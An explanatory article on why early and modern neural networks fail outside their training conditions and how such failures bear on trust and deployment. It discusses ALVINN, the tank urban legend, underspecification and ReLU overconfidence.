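# Brittle Failure in Early Neural Networks and Its Effect on Trust

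## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that picks up a task from examples, where an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Networks of this kind recognise faces, transcribe speech and help to steer cars. They can do these jobs well in conditions that their training data covered and then fail outside them, often with no outward sign that anything is wrong. A common argument holds that such failures would make people distrust neural networks in general, and that the distrust would slow their deployment. It breaks into five claims, and evidence can support or undermine each one separately:

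1. Neural networks fail unpredictably outside their training conditions, meaning the range of situations represented in the data that shaped them.
2. Conventional software fails in a different way, which engineers can manage more easily.
3. People who see a neural network fail like this trust that network less.
4. Their distrust spreads to other neural networks, including ones that had no part in the failure.
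5. Deployment of neural networks slows as a result.

The conclusion depends on every step of the argument. If people distrust only the product that failed, customers can switch to a rival's network, and overall deployment need not slow. If conventional software fails in ways that are just as hard to understand, people have no special reason to single out neural networks.

Versions of the worry are old. In *Neural Nets and Brains*, a post to an online discussion group, Holmen (1992) wrote that in his work as a software engineer, customers kept objecting that networks seemed to be "black boxes", and hearing that the network had worked last time did not reassure them. In December 2018 the computer scientists Ted Lewis and Peter Denning asked about networks in medical diagnosis and weapons control, "How can we trust the networks?" The letter *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine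 Learning* quotes their answer that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but that critical systems will meet new and often unanticipated situations.

### How a network learns from examples

A network consists of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a positive or negative weight that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the basic step. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function g:

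output = g(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

The function g is nonlinear. For example, a step function with a threshold of 0.65 turns a sum of 0.7 into 1 and a sum of 0.2 into 0. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, rises gradually from 0 to 1. Without nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

In the encyclopedia's example, 100 input units stand for features of animals (has hooves, has fangs) and 100 output units stand for kinds of animal. That makes 10,000 weights, far too many to set comfortably by hand, so a training procedure sets them. One such procedure, the delta rule, compares the network's output with the right answer and nudges each weight:

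change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input

If the learning rate is 0.1, the input is 1, and an output unit gives 0.4 when the target is 1, the weight rises by 0.06, and the next output for that animal is a little closer to the target. The computer repeats this for all the examples, usually many times. Backpropagation extends this method to networks with hidden layers between input and output by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

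Engineers normally give each component a written specification. For a learned component, the training examples are the specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Nobody writes down what the network should do with an input that those examples don't include.

Early neural-network systems belong to three periods. From 1958 to 1969 researchers worked on perceptrons, Frank Rosenblatt's networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, until Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that these could not learn some very simple patterns. From 1986 to about 2000 backpropagation revived the field and led to practical systems such as the road-following network ALVINN. From 2012 to 2022 companies deployed the first deep networks, which have many layers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) lists uses in social networks,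 self-driving cars, radiology, speech recognition and translation.

### What a test score covers

Developers judge a network on a held-out test set, examples that they set aside before training so that memorised answers cannot inflate the score. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits and kept 10,000 for testing. A test set of that size gives a precise estimate. If a network's true accuracy is 97%, chance typically moves its score by about 0.2 percentage points.

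*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses p₀ for the source of the training examples and p\* for the source of the inputs in real use. The test score estimates accuracy only on p₀, because the test examples came from p₀ too. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) notes that developers almost always pick the test set at random from the same samples as the training set. If every photograph in the collection came from one hospital's scanner, the test photographs did too, and a high score doesn't show how well the network will perform at another hospital. Amodei and colleagues describe this as an "extremely brittle implicit contract" in which good performance is assured only if p\* and p₀ are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rare in practice.

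Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. Its forms differ in what stays fixed. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input does not, so p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). This is roughly what happens when a speech recogniser trained on quiet recordings is used in a noisy street. Under label shift, the mix of answers changes but each class looks the same, so p₀(x|y) = p\*(x|y), as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a shift can do unlimited damage to performance, but that data shift all the time in practice, often harmlessly.

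People cannot always predict which shifts will harm a network's performance. A brief by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably cope with colour pictures, but it cannot correctly label a fish, because "fish" was never among its options. Those two cases are easy to predict, but others are not, because inputs that look similar to a person can be very different for the network.

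Nor does trouble have to lie at the far edge of the data. Armstrong (1992), in *Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, constructed a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and this output:

f(x) = 40 × σ(10 − 40x) + 40 × σ(40x − 30) − 40

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases through zero. The first hidden unit is therefore on when x is below about 1/4, and the second when x is above about 3/4. At every whole number exactly one of them is on, the terms cancel, and the output stays within 0.002 of zero. A developer who trained and tested only on whole numbers would see a nearly perfect network. At x = 1/2 both units are off and the output is −39.99, more than 22,000 times larger in magnitude than any output in those tests. A finer grid of tests would catch this failure, but Armstrong noted that with ten inputs and a thousand levels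 for each, a full grid has 1000¹⁰ points.

In *Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, DeMers (1992) replied the same day that the example was "completely absurd". Armstrong had chosen the weights by hand. DeMers argued that training would never arrive at them if it started from small weights and used only near-zero targets, and he challenged Armstrong to show how it could. The two were partly addressing different questions. Armstrong's network proves that a network can have a flawless test score and still produce a wild output between the tested points, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such outputs.

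### Robustness, brittleness and silent failure

Robustness is how well performance holds up when something changes. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the research, found the concept ill-defined, largely because different subfields use it to refer to different changes. Three kinds of robustness matter here, and a network can have one without the others.

The first is robustness to internal damage, such as broken connections or wrong weights. Many units share the work in a typical network, so it often keeps functioning after losing some of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with traditional programs, which small faults can bring to a halt. The usual term is graceful degradation, which means that performance declines gradually as damage or difficulty grows. In *Correctness of NNs*, Lambert (1992) counted it among the strengths of networks, but Armstrong (1992) called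 that a half-truth and suggested that one output weight at twice its proper size might disrupt a whole network. In his own two-unit example, doubling one of the output weights makes the output for half of all inputs jump from about 0 to about 40. But a network that small has no spare units to absorb the error, and the argument for graceful degradation was always about larger networks.

Robustness to natural change concerns inputs that differ from the training data without anyone intending harm. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) lists the passage of time, a new location, a different camera and flaws in the image among the common sources of such change, and adds that the cause is often hard to identify.

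Robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs modified by an attacker to fool a network, is a separate matter because the attacker looks for the most damaging change. Some methods can certify that a classification will stay the same for every input within a stated range. This guarantee is useful against small alterations, but it does not cover a snowstorm that changes the picture well beyond that range. The argument about trust rests mainly on natural change, because that is what products encounter in ordinary use.

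Lohn defines a brittle system as one that works well within some bounds and badly outside them. One drone-racing system seems to fit this definition. The National Academies recount that it beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but that human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track. As conditions move further from those in training, a brittle system's performance drops suddenly, while a system that degrades gracefully gets worse gradually. Which of these describes deep networks is an empirical question, and Lohn doubts that they fit either part of the definition. He argues that their error rates are too high for safety-critical work even within bounds, and that their performance declines gradually outside them.

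A silent failure is a wrong output that looks normal and raises no error, so people may not notice it even when performance has fallen sharply. Ordinary software can fail silently too, but many of its faults trigger a warning or stop the program. A network given a strange input will usually still return an answer. It may also assign that answer a high probability, known as its confidence. Amodei and colleagues had seen this themselves in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which did very poorly on noisy speech and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

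*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent failures. The median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours. The sample is small and consists of incidents with documented harm, so the share of silent failures among all AI failures could be quite different.

In this subject, "crash" can mean either that a program stops running or that a vehicle hits something. A driving program that stops running may alert the driver, while one that keeps running but misreads the road may cause a collision.

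### Trust and reliance

Researchers have used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to act, or the act itself. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See that later work often takes as its starting point, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on an autopilot or following a program's advice.

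In their account, beliefs about a system influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the system, and that intention may or may not lead to use. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect use, and someone who doubts their own skill at a task may rely on a machine they do not much trust. A survey of how people feel about self-driving cars therefore measures something different from a count of the people who ride in them, and one can rise while the other falls.

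Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust, in their sense, is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities. It leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust is warranted to the extent that the system's real performance supports it. A drop in trust after a failure therefore corrects a mistake if people had expected too much of the system, but it may lead them to give up a useful tool if their expectations were about right.

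The spread of distrust also depends on what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to one part of a system rather than the whole. A driver with highly specific trust who sees the lane-keeping fail on a wet road will stop trusting the lane-keeping but go on trusting the speech recogniser in the dashboard. If the driver's trust is less specific, the same failure reduces trust in the entire car. Trust spillover is a change of trust in one system because a different system failed, perhaps one from another company with another purpose. In the research on trust between people that Lee and See review, trust in people generally does not reliably track trust in a particular person, which suggests that spillover might be weak. But the research also shows that reputation and gossip shape trust in strangers, and most people know most neural networks only by reputation,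 which suggests that spillover might be stronger.

Finally, slower deployment does not by itself show distrust. Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that no analytical methods existed for certifying networks, and that safety-critical industries therefore typically limited them to advisory roles, if they used them at all. A hospital may slow deployment by keeping a network in an advisory role because there is no accepted way to certify it, even if nobody there has ever seen the network fail.

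## Were the first neural networks robust?

In the 1980s the best-known AI products were expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules that programmers write with help from specialists. Critics called these systems brittle. A rule such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" does nothing when a nurse leaves the temperature blank, and a patient who fits no rule gets either no answer or a foolish one. Supporters of neural networks, who were competing with this approach, promised sturdier systems. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traces a controversy that went against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

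The promise that early neural networks would be robust was partly true, but it concerned broken parts and garbled inputs. A driving network can cope with both and still fail on a road unlike any in its training.

### Memory spread over many connections

The claim that neural networks tolerate damage is as old as the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described two theories of memory. In one, the brain stores a coded image of each thing, like a photographic negative. In the other, which he adopted, it stores no images, and learning only changes the connections between cells. His perceptron passed signals from a "retina" of sensory points through a layer of randomly connected association cells to a few response units. Because any one association could draw on a large share of those cells, Rosenblatt concluded that removing some of them would have no appreciable effect on any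 single association, but would begin to show as a general deficit in all of them.

This arrangement is usually called distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, which uses one unit for each thing the network represents. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

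Simple arithmetic shows why this can protect a network. Suppose a unit receives 100 contributions of 0.1 each, for a sum of 10, and fires when the sum is above 5. If ten connections break, the sum is 9 and the unit still fires. It keeps firing until the fiftieth break, which brings the sum to exactly 5. In a conventional program, deleting one instruction can stop everything, because later instructions need its result.

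The decline is gradual because some inputs exceed the unit's threshold by more than others. A different input might activate only 55 of the 100 connections, for a sum of 5.5. Losing five of those 55 lowers the sum to exactly 5, so the unit stops responding to that input but still responds to the stronger one. As connections fail, a network with many such units therefore stops responding to borderline inputs before it stops responding to clear ones.

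This robustness depends on the connections contributing roughly equal shares. If one connection contributes 6 and the other 99 contribute 4 between them, the total is still 10, but breaking that connection leaves 4 and the unit stops firing. Neither the delta rule nor backpropagation enforces equal shares, since both only reduce the error on the training examples.

### Garbled cues

McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of PDP*, also used "graceful degradation" in another sense, applying it to a network that receives faulty information. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for this style of computing.) Their example is a small network that stores facts about 27 members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has his own unit, linked to units for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation.

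Activating "Shark" and "20s" picks out Ken, the only man who is both. Suppose someone correctly remembers that the man is a Shark, in his 20s, single and a burglar, but wrongly believes that his education ended at junior high school. Ken matches four of these five properties and nobody else matches more than three, so Ken's unit becomes the most active and the network still retrieves his name. A conventional index, which keeps a list of entries for each property, fails when the query contains an error. A programmer can add ways to recover, but the number of combinations to search grows very quickly.

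The gang network is a poor example of tolerance to damage because its representation is local. Removing Ken's unit also removes the link between his properties and his name. A network that handles bad cues well can therefore still work poorly when parts of it are damaged.

Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, listed graceful degradation as a myth. ("Connectionism" is the study of the mind through neural networks.) He largely accepted that networks handled imperfect input better than most of their rivals, but he disputed that this made them the better kind of system. Many rule-based programs of the time coped badly with such input, but someone might build one that coped well, and programs called truth maintenance systems could already reason effectively from incomplete information. On this view, brittleness was a weakness of the expert systems built so far, and perhaps not of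 rules as such. Berkeley thought the same reply worked against claims about resistance to damage.

### What happens when parts break

Biswas and Venkatesh (1990), in *The Devil and the Network*, called the belief in damage tolerance a "folk theorem" and saw only anecdotal evidence for it. They pointed out that it is plainly false as a general statement, because a network may contain "grandmother cells", single units that are indispensable for some task. They set out to prove a version of the claim for networks that spread their information widely.

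An associative memory is a network that stores patterns and restores them from imperfect copies. It has n neurons, each in state +1 or −1, and a memory is one pattern of n states. The network stores memories in the weights between neurons. The weight between two neurons is the number of memories in which their states agree minus the number in which they differ. To recall a memory, each neuron adds up the weighted states of the others and takes the sign of the total as its new state.

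Biswas and Venkatesh then imagined a devil with a pair of scissors who cuts connections at random and leaves each one intact with probability p. For large n, they proved, the number of random memories that the network can hold is about

capacity = (1 − 2ρ)² × pn / (2 ln(pn²))

Here ρ is the fraction of wrong states in a cue that the network must be able to correct in one step. When ρ is zero, the network only has to keep its memories stable. In that case, a network of 10,000 neurons can hold about 271 memories with every connection in place, about 141 with half of the connections gone, and about 31 with nine-tenths gone. It fails completely only when each neuron keeps fewer than roughly ln n connections, where n is the number of neurons, which is about 9 out of 10,000.

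This is graceful degradation in the strict sense, but it depends on spare capacity. A network that stores 100 memories would survive the loss of half its connections. By the formula, the same network storing 250 memories would start to fail after losing about 8% of its connections. The proof also covers only random cuts in a type of network whose weights follow a fixed formula, so it doesn't show whether networks trained by backpropagation would degrade in the same way.

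Researchers can test a trained network by fault injection, which means breaking part of it on purpose and measuring its accuracy again. In one early test, adding noise to the connections of a network that linked words to meanings cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The drop was well short of collapse, but few users would call it graceful degradation. Retraining the network on some of the words also brought back others left out of the retraining, because all the words shared the same weights.

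Designers seldom added redundancy deliberately. Medler and Dawson (1994), in *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, wrote that the field had "mostly" ignored it. They gave a network five copies of its hidden and output units and trained it to steer a simulated robot arm towards an object. Its typical error, averaged over training runs of different lengths, was 0.355, compared with 0.892 for the standard network. They measured learning but did not damage any of the copies. Redundancy also takes more computing time, and when Medler and Dawson counted total processing steps, the redundant network had no advantage early in training.

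Recent experiments show that damaging a few carefully chosen weights can ruin a network. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, one of which holds the sign, so flipping that bit turns 0.8 into −0.8. In the unit with 100 equal contributions, one such flip would lower the sum from 10 to 9.8 without changing the unit's output. But some weights matter far more. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports that flipping two signs in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with about 30 billion weights, reduced its accuracy from 78% to 0%. One or two flips were also enough to ruin networks that find and outline objects in photographs. The attack requires neither data nor optimisation.

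These results don't contradict Biswas and Venkatesh, because their devil cuts at random, and a random fault in a network of that size will usually hit a weight of little importance. The results do bear out Armstrong's 1992 suspicion that one bad weight might disrupt a whole network, and they show that size alone doesn't prevent this. Galil and colleagues also report that protecting a small fraction of the sign bits is a practical defence, so the weakness seems to lie in relatively few places. The folk theorem holds for modest random damage to a network with spare capacity, but it fails when damage hits the few weights on which a network depends heavily.

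### Why damage tolerance does not help with new inputs

Damage tolerance does not indicate how a network will treat an unfamiliar input. It means only that the network's outputs stay nearly the same when some of its parts break. If the output for an unfamiliar picture was wrong before the damage, it will probably be wrong afterward. Suppose the picture activates all 100 connections of the unit described above when it should activate none. The sum is 10, so the unit fires wrongly, and it still fires wrongly after ten connections break.

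Rosenblatt concluded that a perceptron in an environment of random stimuli can learn to associate particular responses with particular stimuli, but has no basis for generalising to new ones. It can do better than chance on a new stimulus if the stimuli fall into classes whose members resemble each other. For this to work, an association cell that responds to one stimulus must be more likely than an average cell to respond to another stimulus of the same class, and less likely than average to respond to a stimulus of a different class. Stimuli resemble each other in this sense if they activate the same cells, whether or not they seem alike to a person.

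Which inputs a network treats as similar can also depend on the rest of its training set. Berkeley discussed a network that learns to recognise dogs from lists of their features. If it also had to learn common items of furniture, and the only three-legged object in its training set were a small stool, it might well class a three-legged dog with the stool, as a thing that does not bark. He added that a network with too many hidden units and too strict a training target may memorise its examples and do no better than chance on anything else.

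### ALVINN

The clearest early example on real roads is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a Chevrolet van fitted with computers, a video camera and a laser range finder.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a network with 1,217 inputs: 960 from a coarse video image of 30 by 32 points, 256 from the range finder, and one indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right and one for the brightness of the road. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. On new pictures from the same generator, it came within two units of the right direction about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through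 a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second.

That was about as accurate as the university's best conventional vision program, which drove the same path twice as fast. But the conventional program had taken many months to develop and tune, while backpropagation produced the network in half an hour once the picture generator existed. In an unplanned test of robustness, Pomerleau replaced the range finder's signal with a constant picture of open ground and saw no noticeable decline in the driving, even though a fifth of the inputs now carried no information. Yet with all its sensors working, the network had trouble at a fork in the road. It could favour two very different directions at once, one for each branch, and the steering then swung between them.

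Artificial pictures took a lot of work to produce, and a generator for highways or open country would have been far harder to write than one for a single-lane road, so by 1990 the network was learning from a human driver. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explained that someone drove the van while the computer took each camera image as an input and the driver's current steering direction as the correct answer. The new network was much smaller, with 960 image points, 5 hidden units and 30 steering units, joined by 4,950 connections. Pomerleau had dropped the second sensor because a single one was enough for any given task, which was sensible but also removed some redundancy. The outputs formed a "hill" of activity around the preferred direction, and the van steered by the centre of the hill, which allowed finer corrections than picking the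 most active unit.

Training the network on a human's driving had a flaw that Pomerleau had foreseen in 1988. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network is never trained on the view from anywhere else. The better the human drives, the less the network learns about recovering from errors. When the network drives, its small errors move the van off centre, where the camera shows scenes that were not in its training. If it responds poorly to them, the van moves further off centre.

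One remedy was for the driver to make mistakes on purpose. In Waibel's lecture slides, also titled *ALVINN*, the driver switches learning off, steers off course, then switches learning back on so that the network trains on the correction. This method took a lot of time, relied on the driver to think of enough different errors, and could be dangerous in traffic.

Pomerleau simulated the mistakes in software. From each camera image the computer generated 14 more, showing the view as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the left or right and turned by up to 6 degrees. A simple steering model supplied the correct answer for each altered image by calculating how the van could get from its imagined position to the point the human driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

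Shifting an image leaves gaps at the edges, where the camera recorded nothing. Filling each gap with the nearest available point produced smears that do not appear on a real drive, and according to Waibel the network learned to use them as a clue to the right steering direction. The solution was to fill each gap with a point further along the line of travel, so that the road and grass continued into the gaps.

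The network also began to forget how to steer through bends after training on a long straight stretch. Pomerleau therefore kept a stock of 200 training images. Each cycle replaced 15 of them with the new camera image and its 14 variants. The computer removed old images with similar steering directions, so that a straight stretch would not push out the images of bends. It then adjusted the weights once on the whole stock.

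Training took about 50 of these cycles, or five minutes, with a person driving roughly a third of a mile at about 4 miles per hour (6 km/h). Afterwards the network could follow the road it had trained on, including parts it had not seen, in various kinds of weather. Separate networks learned a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. Others used the laser to drive in total darkness or to follow railway tracks. The networks drove for up to half a mile at a time, until they reached a dead end or a difficult intersection. They reached 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), which was the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven it.

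Pomerleau trained one network to drive a van on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but when he sent it back the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. He examined the hidden units and found that, because the edges of the road were so faint, the network had learned only weak detectors for them and had relied on the ditch instead. On the return journey the ditch was on the left, and the weak detectors barely kept the van on the road. Pomerleau wrote that his networks tended to rely on any feature that consistently went with the correct steering direction, which later researchers would call shortcut learning.

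The network failed on the same road it had learned, a few minutes' drive from where it had succeeded, which shows that conditions outside a network's training can occur in ordinary places. Because the network had only five hidden units, Pomerleau could examine them and find the cause. The cause suggested a remedy, training on a wider variety of scenes.

In practice, a single network for all roads was less efficient than several specialised ones, but each specialised network could drive on only one type of road, so the system needed a way to choose between them. Pomerleau combined a road-following network with an obstacle-avoiding one through a written rule to follow the road unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn. He also planned to add a map, so that another rule could select the right network for the current stretch of road. The weakness of these rules, as Waibel notes, was that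 they required an accurate map, the van's exact position and detailed knowledge of what each network was good at. Later versions also estimated how reliable each network was at a given moment. ALVINN is therefore weak evidence that networks are superior to rules, since it needed both to drive on more than one kind of road.

### The network that learned the weather

A much more famous failure, involving a tank detector, probably never happened. In the usual version of the story, the US Army wants a network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train a network on half of them, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days,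 so the network has learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

The story of the tank-detecting network illustrates brittle failure well. The photographs held back for testing came from the same two days as the training photographs, so the test could not expose the mistake. But the evidence that it happened is weak. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story from several decades, finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ in nearly every detail, including what the network learned (clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in film development), when it happened (the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War of 1991) and where the pictures were taken from (the ground, the air or a satellite). One man recalled that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

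Some versions describe a different fault, in which the network fails on the photographs that the researchers held back. That would mean it had only memorised its training examples. A network that had learned to recognise the weather would pass that test and fail later.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, did much to establish the current version of the story. He and Stuart Dreyfus told it as a "legend" in a 1992 article. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman pointed out that they gave no source, and that Hubert Dreyfus used almost the same passage in a book published that year. The word "legend" does not appear in the book.

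The tank story could be based on a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so his team could not publish the results. He mentioned no embarrassing failure. A report from the project describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images, so the network may have been unable to make the famous mistake of judging by brightness.

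The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said that the story came from him. In an email reproduced in the post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he described a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. He recalled saying that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone had checked this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk was about Kanal's project and that listeners repeated Fredkin's objection until it was taken for a finding, while secrecy kept the researchers from answering. This is plausible, but nothing firmly connects Fredkin's meeting with Kanal's network.

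People have long cited the legend as a reason for caution. Linda Null and Julie Lobur's textbook on computer organisation presented it as fact and added that many people hesitate to trust something that no human can completely understand. The AI Incident Database's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011) files the debunking essay as a report on an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". If failures make people distrust neural networks, this story may have had that effect even though the failure may never have happened.

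Other cases are better documented but less dramatic, such as Pomerleau's ditch. Marvin Minsky recalled another in 2011. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish the scores of Bach chorales from those of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that pages in one group tended to have a single whole note in a bottom corner, where the other group had four quarter notes. His friend checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron had been using that corner to tell them apart.

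## Why does a network fail on inputs unlike its training data?

Pomerleau could trace his van's trouble to a ditch because the network had only five hidden units to examine. A deep network has millions of weights, and finding the cause of a single wrong answer is rarely so easy. Researchers have had more success explaining why such failures happen in general, and four mechanisms account for much of what they see. Training constrains a network only where there is data. Beyond the data, the outputs of the units in many deep networks continue in straight lines, which drives confidence up. Training also strengthens any feature that correlates with the right answer, even if it is unrelated to the task. And when a network has thousands of inputs, a tiny change in each can add up to a large change in the output.

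### Many functions fit the same data

Training looks for weights that make the average error small. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that measures how far this output is from the correct answer y. With n training examples, training tries to minimise

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Only training inputs appear in this formula. Two functions that agree on all n examples therefore have exactly the same average loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose the examples are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly, but so does

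f(x) = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 5 the added term is 60c. The output there is 5 if c is 0, 65 if c is 1, and −55 if c is −1, and the three examples give no reason to prefer one of these answers to another.

Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, so testing on it can catch a network that has only memorised its examples, but not one that fails only on inputs the source never produces. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data.

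The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast that uses no neural network. It depends on the transmission rate β and on D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, and early case counts determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet in this model about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early case counts, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Two forecasts that matched the early data equally well could differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

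Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, which leaves even more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its rank on the pixelated ones.

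D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions, again identical except for chance elements of training, varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. For two of the versions, the researchers compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often it was present. The two matched closely on the four familiar cameras but not on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation.

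The random seed explains only part of the failure. Average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was about 20%, so even an unusually good copy got roughly three-quarters of them wrong. Something that all 50 copies had in common must explain most of the failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, since changing the seed turns up only a few of the functions that would fit the data. But when they tested a network that classifies skin conditions, the differences between copies on three of the four skin types they checked were no larger than chance would produce.

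Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple linear formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. All 1,000 were about equally accurate for British participants, and a formula's accuracy for them was only weakly related to its accuracy for other groups (a rank correlation of 0.135). Underspecification is therefore as much a reason to distrust many ordinary statistical models as it is to distrust neural networks.

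Recent work supports the point that fitting the training data does not determine what a network has learned. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) repeated an older experiment in which a network is trained on photographs with randomly shuffled labels. A large network can learn these labels even though they no longer have anything to do with the pictures. Khaitan and Banerjee then measured how differently the network's connections respond to different classes. The average separation was 0.365 after training on the real labels, but only 0.012 after training on shuffled ones, close to the 0.008 of an untrained network. When they gave the properly trained network stylised versions of familiar objects, the average separation dropped to 0.064. These measurements describe the problem but do not explain it. The shuffled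 network is also an extreme case, because it would fail an ordinary held-out test, while the copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained all passed.

Whether a network fails on an unfamiliar input may depend only on a random number used in training. A developer who has thoroughly tested one copy therefore cannot assume that a retrained copy with the same score will behave the same way on such inputs.

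### Confidence far from the data

Underspecification leaves open what a network will do far from its training data. For one very common type of network, mathematicians can say more. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero, so its output is max(0, x). Consider a network with a single such unit, whose score is

z(x) = max(0, x) − 1

and which turns this score into a probability with the sigmoid. Suppose that all the training inputs lay between −3 and 3. At x = 2 the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. At x = 10 the score is 9 and the probability is 0.9999. The network is far more confident at 10, although no training input was anywhere near it. To the right of zero the score is a straight line whose slope depends on the data between 0 and 3, and there is nothing further out to bend it.

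Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in ReLU networks of any depth. A network that chooses among K classes computes a score for each, f₁ to f_K, and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of class k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

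The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 9 gives it 0.9999, as in the example.

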